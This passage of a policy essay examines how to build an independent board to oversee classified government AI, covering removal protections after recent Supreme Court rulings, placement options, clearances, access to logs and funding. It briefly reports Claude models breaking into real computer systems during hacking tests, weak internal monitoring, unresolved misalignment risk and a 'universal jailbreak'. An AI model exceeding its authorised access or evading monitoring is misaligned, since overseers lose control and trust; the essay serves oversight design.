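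Even this arrangement may not last. Williams's term ended in January 2026 under the original calendar. Unless Trump has reappointed her, she can stay only until late January 2027, after which nobody would remain to satisfy the policy.

The board had earlier lost its quorum without any dismissals. Members left and nobody replaced them, so it lacked a quorum from January 2017 to October 2018 and could not issue even its routine reports to Congress, according to PCLOB's *Semi-Annual Reports*. Trump said early in 2017 that he had left hundreds of government posts empty because they were "unnecessary to have", as quoted in The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). Counting only these two gaps, the board was without a quorum for more than a third of the ten years to December 2026.

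### Keeping enough members in place

*Holdover service* lets members stay on after their terms end, which helps when appointments are slow. FAS's *Senate Confirms Chair of Privacy & Civil Liberties Oversight Board* reported that the Senate took almost a year and a half to confirm David Medine as the privacy board's chairman. Members of that board may now hold over for up to a year. Before 2022, they sometimes had to leave after 60 days if the president had nominated nobody. A much longer period would be risky because members in holdover have no fixed term. They can lose their jobs as soon as the Senate confirms a successor, and the president decides when to nominate one.

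Vacancies would be filled faster if acting members took over automatically. The law on temporary appointments does not let a president install acting members on most independent boards, which is sensible, since he could otherwise dismiss his critics and immediately replace them. Congress could instead have the Senate confirm alternates along with the members, and the longest-serving alternate would step in when a seat became vacant. On a board overseeing classified AI, the alternates would already hold clearances. Having three alternates would also raise the number of people a president must dismiss to leave a five-member board without its quorum of three from three to six, which a determined president might still do but would find hard to present as routine.

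A lower quorum for urgent matters is harder to get right. A president could control the board by keeping only its most agreeable member if one member had the powers of all five, or disable it through dismissals if one member had none. The nuclear safety board had a compromise in 2025, when its last member could still issue formal recommendations, but only for a few months. An AI board could let a single member impose a short restriction on a dangerous system or warn Congress, but require a full quorum for approvals so that no one could gain them by emptying the board.

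That rule would also give agencies a reason to want the seats filled. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, whose approval companies need to build gas pipelines, lost its quorum in February 2017. The pipeline industry complained, and the commission regained its quorum by August. The privacy board, whose permission nobody needed, did not regain its quorum until October 2018, under the same president and Senate. The incentive fails if somebody powerful wants the agency idle. Opponents of the Export-Import Bank kept it without a quorum from 2015 to 2019, so it could not approve large loans. Senators who disliked military AI could do the same to an AI board, and the armed forces would need a lawful way around the blockage.

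When a board that only advises loses its members, career staff can do some of its work. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms*, reports that when Trump emptied the leadership of the federal election commission that sets voting-machine standards in July 2026, staff could continue daily operations, but the vacancies threatened decisions on technology and standards. An AI board would exist to make decisions of that kind.

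Some countries divide the power to appoint. Italy's constitutional court has 15 judges, who serve single nine-year terms. The president, parliament and the highest courts each choose five, so none of them can pack the court alone. But the court needs 11 judges to sit, so any of the three could stop it by leaving its five seats empty. In late 2024 parliament's failure to fill four seats left the court with the minimum of 11. Members chosen this way may also come to see themselves as delegates of whoever chose them. In the United States the president must nominate senior executive officials, though Congress can require the president to consult others first or can invite the national academies to suggest names.

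The strongest protection is to deny the executive the power to dismiss members. In Britain, Judicial Commissioners can be removed only by a vote of both Houses of Parliament, except in a few cases such as imprisonment or bankruptcy. But their terms last only three years and the prime minister decides whether to renew them, so a government that disliked a commissioner's refusals could wait for the term to end and decline to renew it. The head of the GAO is better protected, serving a single 15-year term that only Congress can start proceedings to cut short. Because that official works for the legislature, Congress could not easily copy the arrangement for a board inside the executive branch.

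### Long terms and dated expertise

A member who hopes for another term has a reason to please the president who will decide on it. The privacy board's statute allows any number of reappointments, so its members may have that incentive every six years. The European Central Bank avoids the problem by giving members of its executive board a single eight-year term. An AI board should also use single terms, but long ones suit it less well than a central bank because expertise in AI goes out of date faster. A central banker can still use the reasoning in Kydland and Prescott's 1977 paper. A machine-learning researcher who joined an AI board in December 2020, two years before ChatGPT, would be judging models until 2034 if terms lasted 14 years, as they do for Federal Reserve governors.

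Time since appointment is a crude measure of how outdated a member's expertise is. Members who examined unreleased systems every month might know more about the latest models than most outside researchers. They would, however, lose practice in building and breaking such systems, and with it the ability to notice when a test is too easy. Part-time service could help them stay in practice. All of the privacy board's members except the chair are part-time and keep other jobs. But many of the other jobs open to AI experts are with developers or depend on developers' money.

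Mixed terms look more promising. On a nine-member board with single, staggered nine-year terms, one seat comes up each year, a president fills four seats in four years, and members have served four and a half years on average. If six members instead served 12-year terms and three technical specialists served six-year terms, a president would still fill four seats, two of each kind, but the specialists' average time served would fall to three years. The drawback is that one president would choose two of the three people best able to read the test results. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring the specialists to send their written findings, with any dissent attached, to all nine members before the board votes.

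## Choosing where the board sits

Fixed terms protect a board's members only if the president has to respect them. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided two cases about when he must. This depends mainly on what a body does and which branch of government it belongs to, so Congress has to decide where to put an AI board before it can know how far it may protect the board's members.

### The Federal Trade Commission loses its protection

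In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). By law a president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump accused them of none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Six of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that Congress could not limit his power to remove commissioners in this way.

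Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution's statement that "the executive Power" belongs to one president. A president cannot carry out every law himself, so officials have to act for him. Roberts argued that if the president cannot dismiss them, he does not control them, and voters cannot fairly blame him for what they do. He also pointed out that when the First Congress created the first government departments in 1789, it accepted that the president could dismiss their heads.

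In Humphrey's Executor (1935), the Court allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from at-will removal because it regarded their work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts overruled that decision. He considered it executive power when the FTC writes binding rules, judges companies accused of breaking them and sues for penalties. Under his broad test, an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out "a congressional mandate against private parties".

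Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), she pointed out that no clause of the Constitution specifically addresses removal, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She thought the early evidence was too mixed to justify overturning such a long practice. She also asked why only an agency concerned with monetary policy should be exempt from the rule, and predicted "chaos" in the lower courts.

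### The Federal Reserve keeps its protection

In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices let her stay in her post while she challenged the dismissal. They ruled on the narrow ground that a governor with a fixed term and for-cause protection is entitled to see the evidence and answer it, and that a social media post demanding Cook's resignation did not give her that chance.

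Roberts, again writing for the majority, also upheld the for-cause rule itself. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and kept both free of presidential control because the founders feared political manipulation of money. In his view, the Federal Reserve continues that tradition.

Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined both majorities. The other three justices who sided with Cook would also have protected the FTC. Among the four dissenters, Justice Clarence Thomas wanted either to avoid the constitutional question or to strike down the protection. The other three objected mainly to settling so much so early in the case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

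Just Security's *The Federal Reserve Exception to the Slaughter Rule* finds the historical basis for the exception weak. The early banks were private companies, so their directors were never government officials whom a president could dismiss, while the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors is a public regulator. Alexander Hamilton, who proposed the First Bank, also wanted the Treasury Secretary, whom the president could dismiss, to be able to inspect it. The essay argues that future justices might narrow the exception or extend it to other work that needs nonpartisan administration.

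### What an AI board could claim

A new AI agency could hardly use the Federal Reserve's argument. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Supreme Court may look for a Founding-era precedent before it allows another exception, and no early American body seems to have checked the president's weapons or intelligence work from outside his control. The president is also commander in chief, so military AI is closer to his powers than banking is. Congress could not solve the problem by giving the job to the Federal Reserve either. In a footnote, the Court declined to suggest that Congress could assign it new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

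The rulings leave more room for a board that only investigates and reports. Roberts acknowledged that some offices carry no executive power, and that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. He did not say exactly where executive power begins. A board that approved only the government's own systems would be deciding how the executive branch does its job, even though it would not be acting against private parties. The present majority would probably consider that role no less executive than regulating a company.

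Congress should also plan for a court striking down the board members' protection from dismissal. The Supreme Court has usually struck out an unlawful removal rule and left the agency's powers in place. If Congress gave an AI board the power to approve or stop systems and barred the president from dismissing its members, a court could remove the protection and keep the power. The president would then control a body that could clear his own systems and block those of a developer he disliked. Courts ask what Congress would have preferred, so Congress should state its preference in the statute. The statute could provide that if a court strikes down the protection, the board keeps only its power to report.

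Long terms will not help much if members hold executive power. As the Supreme Court explained, when an official has no protection from removal, a fixed term limits how long the official can serve but does not guarantee that long in office. A board member could then be removed at any point in a ten-year term.

In the United States, a board could sit in any of five places, which differ in who controls its members, what they can see and whom they can bind.

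| Placement | Who can dismiss the members | Access to classified material | Power over a government programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | The president, at will if they hold executive power | Good, if the security agencies cooperate | Possible, but the president can replace the members |
| Body inside Congress | Congress or its leaders | Depends on a statute and on the agencies' compliance | None beyond investigating and reporting |
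| Supervised industry body | Its own board | Only for people whom the government clears | Indirect, through the developers that supply models |
| Company trust | Whoever the company's rules allow | Little or none | None |
| Board inside a government AI project | The president | The best of the five | Strong, until the president overrules it |

### An executive agency built on the testing centre

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, a permanent agency whose director reports to the Secretary of Commerce or another cabinet member. Once the centre had enough expertise, the most capable models would need its evaluation before public release. The centre could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its own response. The centre would also get access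 to classified computers and help from specialists in the security agencies.

The plan works less well for secret systems. A model built only for the Pentagon has no public release, so nothing would trigger the evaluation. OpenAI partly fills this gap by proposing that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, but agencies could still use a system that had done badly in one. If the centre missed a deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model anyway. A president who found the evaluations inconvenient could leave the centre short of money.

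ARI wants a stronger regulator, possibly in the Commerce Department, that sets binding standards and penalises developers that fall short. It would cover models that developers use only internally. A dedicated team would examine each developer's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. In an emergency, named senior officials could halt development or recall a model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

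That court review brings in judges, whom the president cannot dismiss. But judges would hear a case only after officials had issued an order, so they could restrain a reckless regulator but would have nothing to review if officials failed to act. ARI's standards would still apply to a model when someone else, including an agency, uses it, though the duties fall on the developer. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would give Congress some leverage, as the approaching expiry of Section 215 did in the debate over telephone records.

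Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, objects in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that any federal AI regulator would now answer to the White House. The article responds to a post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The objection is strongest for classified systems, because the president would be in charge of both the regulator and the agencies using the models.

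Congress might still be able to protect lower-ranking officials from removal. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the FTC ruling does not directly address "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official, although it opens their protection to challenge too. In two older cases, the Court let Congress restrict the removal of certain inferior officers whom department heads had appointed. The Commerce Secretary could therefore appoint AI examiners but be allowed to dismiss them only for cause. An examiner might then keep her job after an unwelcome finding, but the Secretary could still reject the finding.

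Congress could also require the president to explain a dismissal. The president must already give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal department. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without notice. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

### A body inside the legislature

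Congress can keep a board out of the president's control by making it part of the legislature, but then the board cannot carry out the law. The leading case is Bowsher v. Synar (1986). Congress had told the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, to specify the spending cuts needed to reduce the deficit, and the president had to make them. The Supreme Court struck down the arrangement, holding that Congress kept control over the execution of its own law because it could remove the Comptroller General.

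A congressional AI board could therefore examine systems, question officials and publish findings, but it could not approve or stop anything. The leaders of the two houses should appoint its members, as they do the director of the Congressional Budget Office. Officials with a connection to the presidency are less secure from removal. In 2025 Trump tried to remove Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Copyright Office. Her office is part of the Library of Congress, whose head the president appoints. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Supreme Court has let her stay for now without ruling on the merits.

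A board that answers to Congress could also face political pressure. In 1995 Congress cut off funding for its own Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on scientific questions since the 1970s, and the office closed. Roberts made a related point in the FTC case, quoting an earlier opinion that independent agencies are insulated from the president but "not from politics". An AI board could lose its budget in the same way if its findings embarrassed a powerful committee chairman or a contractor in his state.

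The board would also have difficulty getting access to records. The GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but not if the records concern activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A president could use a similar exemption to keep much of the government's most sensitive AI from the board, so Congress would need to give the board a stronger right of access than the GAO has.

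### A supervised industry body

A *self-regulatory organization* is a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a version for AI with industry funding and a board of independent technical experts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal.

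Later that month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a body. They reached no agreement, and The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that progress stopped after officials circulated a draft executive order. The accord the companies signed in September relies instead on their own directors and auditors.

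Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, works out the institutional details most fully. Every developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join the proposed body. Its staff would test models, including those that developers use only internally. A developer could appeal a decision to the board, then to a government supervisor, and then to a federal court. The supervisor would grow out of the evaluation teams at the Commerce Department's testing centre. A levy on providers of computing power would fund the whole arrangement.

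Thomas accepts that the president would control the supervisor, and he relies on the private board for independence. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. He thinks this would prevent the president from dismissing them.

The law may not let the board have both its independence and its powers. Courts let a private body make binding rules only when a government agency can review them. The supervisor in Thomas's proposal would have to approve every rule, and could also veto new board members, control the budget and write its own rule if the board failed to act. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The more freedom the board has from its supervisor, the more likely a court is to find that it is wrongly exercising government power. But if the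 supervisor is strict enough to satisfy the court, the president can use it to influence the board.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. When all 22 vote, the industry governors need only two public votes for a majority, while the public governors must all vote together to outvote a united industry group. Thomas would give independent governors a margin of two or three seats, and with a three-seat margin they could lose one vote and still win. But he would also require new governors to have majority support from both groups. On a board like FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could then block any candidate for an independent seat.

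For classified systems, the chief weakness is that government agencies are not members of the body. It could stop a developer from supplying a model that had failed its tests, but it could not control which tools an agency later connected to the model or which network the model ran on. Its examiners would also need clearances for the most sensitive cyber and biological tests, and the government could withhold those clearances.

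Gadinis prefers a less powerful board that would write AI safety standards, much as a board now does for international accounting, with auditors checking that each developer follows them. International accounting standards began in 1973 as the work of a professional club. In 2001 a board replaced the club, with full-time members who left their firms and drew salaries from a foundation. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the private board would have no power to punish anyone, so somebody else would have to make its standards compulsory. Congress could do so for agencies as well as companies, though private auditors would still need permission to see the agencies' work.

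Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. That seems right for secret government systems, regardless of the industry's motives. Developers can supply expertise and inspect their own models, but no private body has the authority to tell a military agency what it may do.

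### A company trust

A company can also limit its own managers' power. Anthropic announced the details of its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and have the right to choose a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined the trust in July 2026.

Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, so neither the president nor the company's chief executive appoints them. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's experience shows how weak a company's internal check can be. Its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but within a week he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Gadinis concludes that procedures bind a company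 only when someone outside the company inspects them.

A trust can oversee company-confidential systems better than most outsiders can, because the directors it chooses can question staff and delay a model. It has no such authority over classified use. To examine that use, a trustee would need a clearance and an agency's agreement that she had a need to know. If the directors refused to sell a model for a use they considered dangerous, the agency could buy from a rival company without such a trust.

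### A board inside a government-run project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. If frontier development moved into a single government project, an industry body would have few companies to regulate and a trust would have no sale to block, so the overseers would have to work inside the project.

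The Atomic Energy Commission was an early attempt at this. Five civilian commissioners ran the American nuclear weapons programme, with advice from a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. In October 1949 the committee unanimously advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, and the commissioners agreed by three votes to two. President Truman decided to go ahead in January 1950.

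The scientists and commissioners had the access that an outside board would struggle to get, and they used it to give the president unwelcome advice. Truman was entitled to reject it, because building such a weapon was a political choice. It is more worrying that the commission withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954, when he was only a consultant, and that his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges against him. A project's leaders can therefore silence a critic by taking away his access to the evidence, without formally dismissing him.

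Members of an AI project's board would also find it hard to recommend stopping work they had helped to plan. They should have no part in running the project and should have the right to report to Congress even if the project's director objects. But the president could dismiss them if they held executive power.

### Dividing the work between two bodies

No placement in the American system seems to give a board both secure tenure and power over a government programme. Congress could get some of each by dividing the job. A congressional board would examine AI systems and report on them, and an executive official would decide whether to use the systems.

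It is hard to make the official respond. A congressional board's recommended restriction probably could not lawfully take effect automatically when an agency missed its deadline, because no executive official would have acted on it. The Court rejected a similar arrangement in Bowsher.

Congress could instead tie the consequence to the agency's own conduct. For example, it might let an agency spend money on a covered system only if the agency's head had certified within the past year that he had read the board's latest findings and had either accepted them or given reasons for rejecting them. Congress often makes spending depend on such certifications. The agency head would still make the final decision, but he would have to respond to the report to keep the system running.

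An executive board with approval powers would be worth adding only if Congress accepted that the president could replace its members. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes members from the minority party. The president could still remove members under those rules, but emptying the minority seats would leave the board unable to approve new systems.

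### Where parliament can protect tenure

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so Parliament can use ordinary legislation to protect an official from ministers. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits government departments, serves a single ten-year term and can be dismissed only after both Houses vote for it. The Judicial Commissioners have similar protection during their shorter terms, and their refusals bind MI5. A British AI board could therefore have both members protected from dismissal and a veto over a secret government programme.

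Britain has not yet used this freedom for AI. The government created its AI Security Institute in 2023 inside a department and without its own statute. The institute has still published unwelcome findings about companies. Gadinis describes how the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and published its finding of a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past the model's safeguards. Publishing a similar finding about a British intelligence agency's system would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

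Parliament can abolish a board as well as protect it, and a British government usually has a majority in the House of Commons. In 2010 ministers announced that they would abolish the Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of local councils, but they needed an Act of Parliament to do so, and the commission did not close until 2015. Members of an AI board with similar protection would have time to defend their work in public, whereas the White House gave Democratic members of the American privacy board two days to resign.

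## Securing access, expert staff and money

MI5 misled Britain's Judicial Commissioners about how it stored data, even though British rules stop ministers from dismissing them. Protection from dismissal does not make a board independent in practice if the agency under review decides who gets a clearance, which documents the board sees and whose computers run the tests. The board also needs a legal right of access to people, records and computers, and funding that the agencies and developers cannot cut off.

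### What examining a secret model takes

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors see a developer's model internals, training processes, use of computing power and governance records, and interview its staff. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) adds incident records, logs and code to this list. A board overseeing a classified system would need much the same information from the developer, as well as records from the agency that uses the model.

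| What the board needs | What it could not find out otherwise |
|---|---|
| The model itself, set up as the agency uses it | Whether test results hold in the field, where the model has other tools and network connections |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for somebody who got past them. A refusal to design a pathogen does not show that the model is unable to |
| Training records | Whether the developer trained the model on the test questions |
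| Logs of internal use | What the model does when nobody is testing it |
| Incident reports | Which safeguards have failed, and how staff responded |
| Interviews with staff, without their managers | Which doubts never reached a written report |
| Enough computing power to run tests | Whether a reported score is right, and whether more effort would produce a higher one |

Agencies will be tempted to offer summaries instead of logs, and a summary can be wrong even when the people who wrote it are honest. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests, and disclosed three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling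 records for METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An overseer given only the company's original list would have missed the fourth incident, even though the company believed the list was complete.

Model versions without safeguards should be easy to supply, since Anthropic describes running hacking tests on such versions as standard practice. Computing power is harder to supply. If the board borrows an agency's machines, the agency's staff can see which tests it runs and can put other work first. Keeping copies of every important model on the board's own machines would avoid this but make the board a target. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. A reasonable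 compromise is to put the board's computers inside the secure buildings where the models already are, and to let only the board's staff operate those computers.

Full access would still leave some doubt. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance that an audit can give, and the best current practice reaches the lowest level. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the techniques for reaching that level do not exist yet.

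### Who grants the clearances

Executive agencies decide who gets a security clearance in the United States, so officials can influence who on the board examines their systems. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance. It added that courts are reluctant to intrude on such decisions "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

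A government can stop an inquiry by denying its investigators security clearances. In early 2006 the Justice Department's ethics office began to examine whether the department's lawyers had acted properly in approving the NSA's wiretapping without warrants. Its investigators needed clearances for the programme, but President George W. Bush refused them, and the office closed the inquiry in May. The department had cleared the investigators looking into how the programme leaked to the press. Bush relented in November 2007, after a new attorney general took office, and the ethics office reopened its inquiry 18 months after closing it.

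Delay is harder to notice than refusal and can do similar damage. A specialist who waited eight months for a clearance would lose a ninth of a six-year term. If a new five-member board needed three members for a quorum, delays in clearing three members would keep it from starting work. Clearance rules also shrink the pool of candidates. Foreign nationals cannot get the clearances needed for sensitive cyber and biological tests, as Thomas points out, and many AI researchers in the United States are not citizens.

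Congress could set a deadline for decisions on access, perhaps 90 days, and grant temporary access if the agency missed it. It could also require the agency's head to sign any refusal and send the reasons to the intelligence committees. A judge could be allowed to examine in private whether an agency had withdrawn a clearance in retaliation for a finding. A president might respond that the Constitution gives him final authority over who sees secrets, and some language in the Egan opinion would support him. These rules would therefore be more effective at exposing obstruction than at preventing it.

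### How the nuclear safety board lost access

A clearance only makes a person eligible to see information. In May 2018, the Energy Department restricted what the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board could see, even though the board had cleared staff and a statutory right of access. The department's Order 140.1 allowed officials to withhold drafts and other internal deliberative documents. It also excluded facilities the department rated as less hazardous and defined public safety as the safety of people outside a site's boundary, which left out workers inside. Contractors had to coordinate their dealings with the board through the department.

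The board objected that its statute contained none of these limits, and began a series of public hearings that August. Congress settled the dispute in the annual defence bill in December 2019. The Secretary of Energy must now give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, people and information it considers necessary. Congress also wrote worker safety into the board's mission. In return, it barred the board from publishing the department's deliberations. The department revised its order in 2020, and the two bodies signed an information-sharing agreement in 2022.

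The most useful part of that law lets the board decide what access is necessary. An agency that decides what is relevant can describe almost any refusal as complying with the statute. But the Secretary may still turn away anyone who lacks a clearance or a need to know, and the department grants the clearances. The law also sets no automatic penalty for refusing, which helps explain how the department could deny eight of the board's requests in six months in 2026.

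Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency has a broader right. Its 2019 statute entitles it to timely access to any information held by a federal department, including legal advice, except confidential Cabinet papers. It can also demand explanations from officials. But in its early annual reports, it complained that it could not independently search the records of Canada's electronic-intelligence agency. That agency's employees found the documents and handed them over, so the reviewers could not be sure they had everything. An AI board should be able to run its own searches.

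There also needs to be a consequence when an agency refuses to give a board access. A board with approval powers can decline to clear any system it has not fully examined. A congressional board cannot do that, but Congress could require the agency head to list every access request the agency refused in the spending certificate proposed for such a board.

### What METR learned from seeing more

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is a rare example of how much access affects an evaluator's judgement. In August, Anthropic published a redacted report on the risks of its models and gave METR the internal version. In one section, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from misalignment to be low as of July.

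Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes monitoring that includes automated reviews of what models have done inside the company and tools that block some actions in advance. The internal version contained examples that the public one lacked, and these persuaded METR's reviewers that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

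The reviewers still could not rule out misalignment. They called the report "far from adequate" for doing so with confidence, and doubted that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk. Their agreement with Anthropic may not hold for long, because it depends on a limit to the models' abilities that each new model may remove. They also worked from a document that the company had written, and from that alone they could not tell whether the withheld examples were typical or whether the logs contained worse ones.

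METR had more access in a second project, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that from August to October METR received test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of training, and talked to the researchers who understood them. The public report had put the acceleration below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic said the true figure could plausibly be above two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration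 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

Anthropic gave all of this access voluntarily and could decline individual requests. METR did not try the unreleased models, and had not asked to. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot project early in the year in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. An evaluator whose access varies this much between projects cannot easily tell whether a company is becoming safer.

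According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and office space. It also gave up any veto over their published risk analysis. In September, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, too many social ties to the industry, and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away.

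The ties have not kept METR from reporting unfavorable findings. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered an earlier report from February 2026, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. But Gyges is right about authority. The company can end the arrangement when it likes, and might do so just when the findings became most serious. The six people from METR also have no right to follow a model into a classified network.

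### Examiners who work on site

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the plan for embedded evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors and the inspectors who work at nuclear plants have legal authority.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at most American nuclear power sites. The owner must give them an office and the same immediate access to the plant as regular employees, and may not let staff warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors walk through the control room, read maintenance records and watch repairs, so they see how staff run the plant between formal inspections. Resident inspectors are probably more necessary for AI systems than for reactors, because developers change the systems so often that a test result can be out of date within weeks.

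Examiners also work all year at the largest American banks, which cannot lawfully refuse to show them their books. Congress made it easier for banks to be candid by letting them show a supervisor a confidential legal document without losing the right to keep it from everyone else. An AI law would need a similar rule, or developers' lawyers would advise them to hand over as little as possible.

In 2026 two professors at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, proposed supervising the leading AI laboratories in this way. They described banks as "too dynamic for one-time approval" and thought the same of the laboratories, according to passages quoted in *Experts Everywhere*, a blog post attacking the idea. Industry fees could fund the supervisor. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would be partly insulated from daily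 political pressure. That is about as much protection as an executive agency with real powers can have after the Supreme Court's ruling on the Federal Trade Commission.

*Experts Everywhere* raises two objections. One is that supervisors failed to prevent the collapse of Silvergate, Signature and First Republic banks in spring 2023. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank, which also failed that spring, suggests that the problem was slow enforcement rather than a lack of access. Supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks, but had been slow to make it act on them.

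The other objection is that government employees would leak the laboratories' secrets or lose them to Chinese hackers. This is a serious worry for company-confidential systems but matters less for classified ones, because the government already holds those secrets and the board would add only a few dozen people to the thousands who may work with them.

For a classified model, the board would need resident inspectors at both the developer and the agency that uses the model. The inspectors would work in the same secure rooms as the operators, which would help with access but make it easier for them to grow close to the people they inspect.

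The boards would also need freedom to investigate. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, so outsiders should form their own hypotheses and look for evidence. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. If she is right, examiners who only checked an agency's paperwork would miss most of the important evidence.

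### Three ways to pay for a board

Most federal agencies depend on annual *appropriations*, the money Congress votes them each year. This keeps an agency answerable to elected representatives, but it also lets a few of them cut its funding until it can't do its work, without having to defend abolishing it. A president can propose a smaller budget each year, and a government shutdown can send the staff home. The Commerce Department's testing centre depends on annual appropriations.

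The Federal Reserve pays its own costs, mostly from interest on the bonds it owns, and sends any surplus to the Treasury, so no congressional committee can threaten its budget over an interest-rate decision. An AI board would own no bonds, so it could have this protection only if Congress funded it from another organization's income.

Congress lets the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau take its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal limit, without an annual vote. Lenders argued that this violated the Constitution's rule that money may leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two, holding that a law is an appropriation if it authorises spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes. Congress could therefore give an AI board a permanent income.

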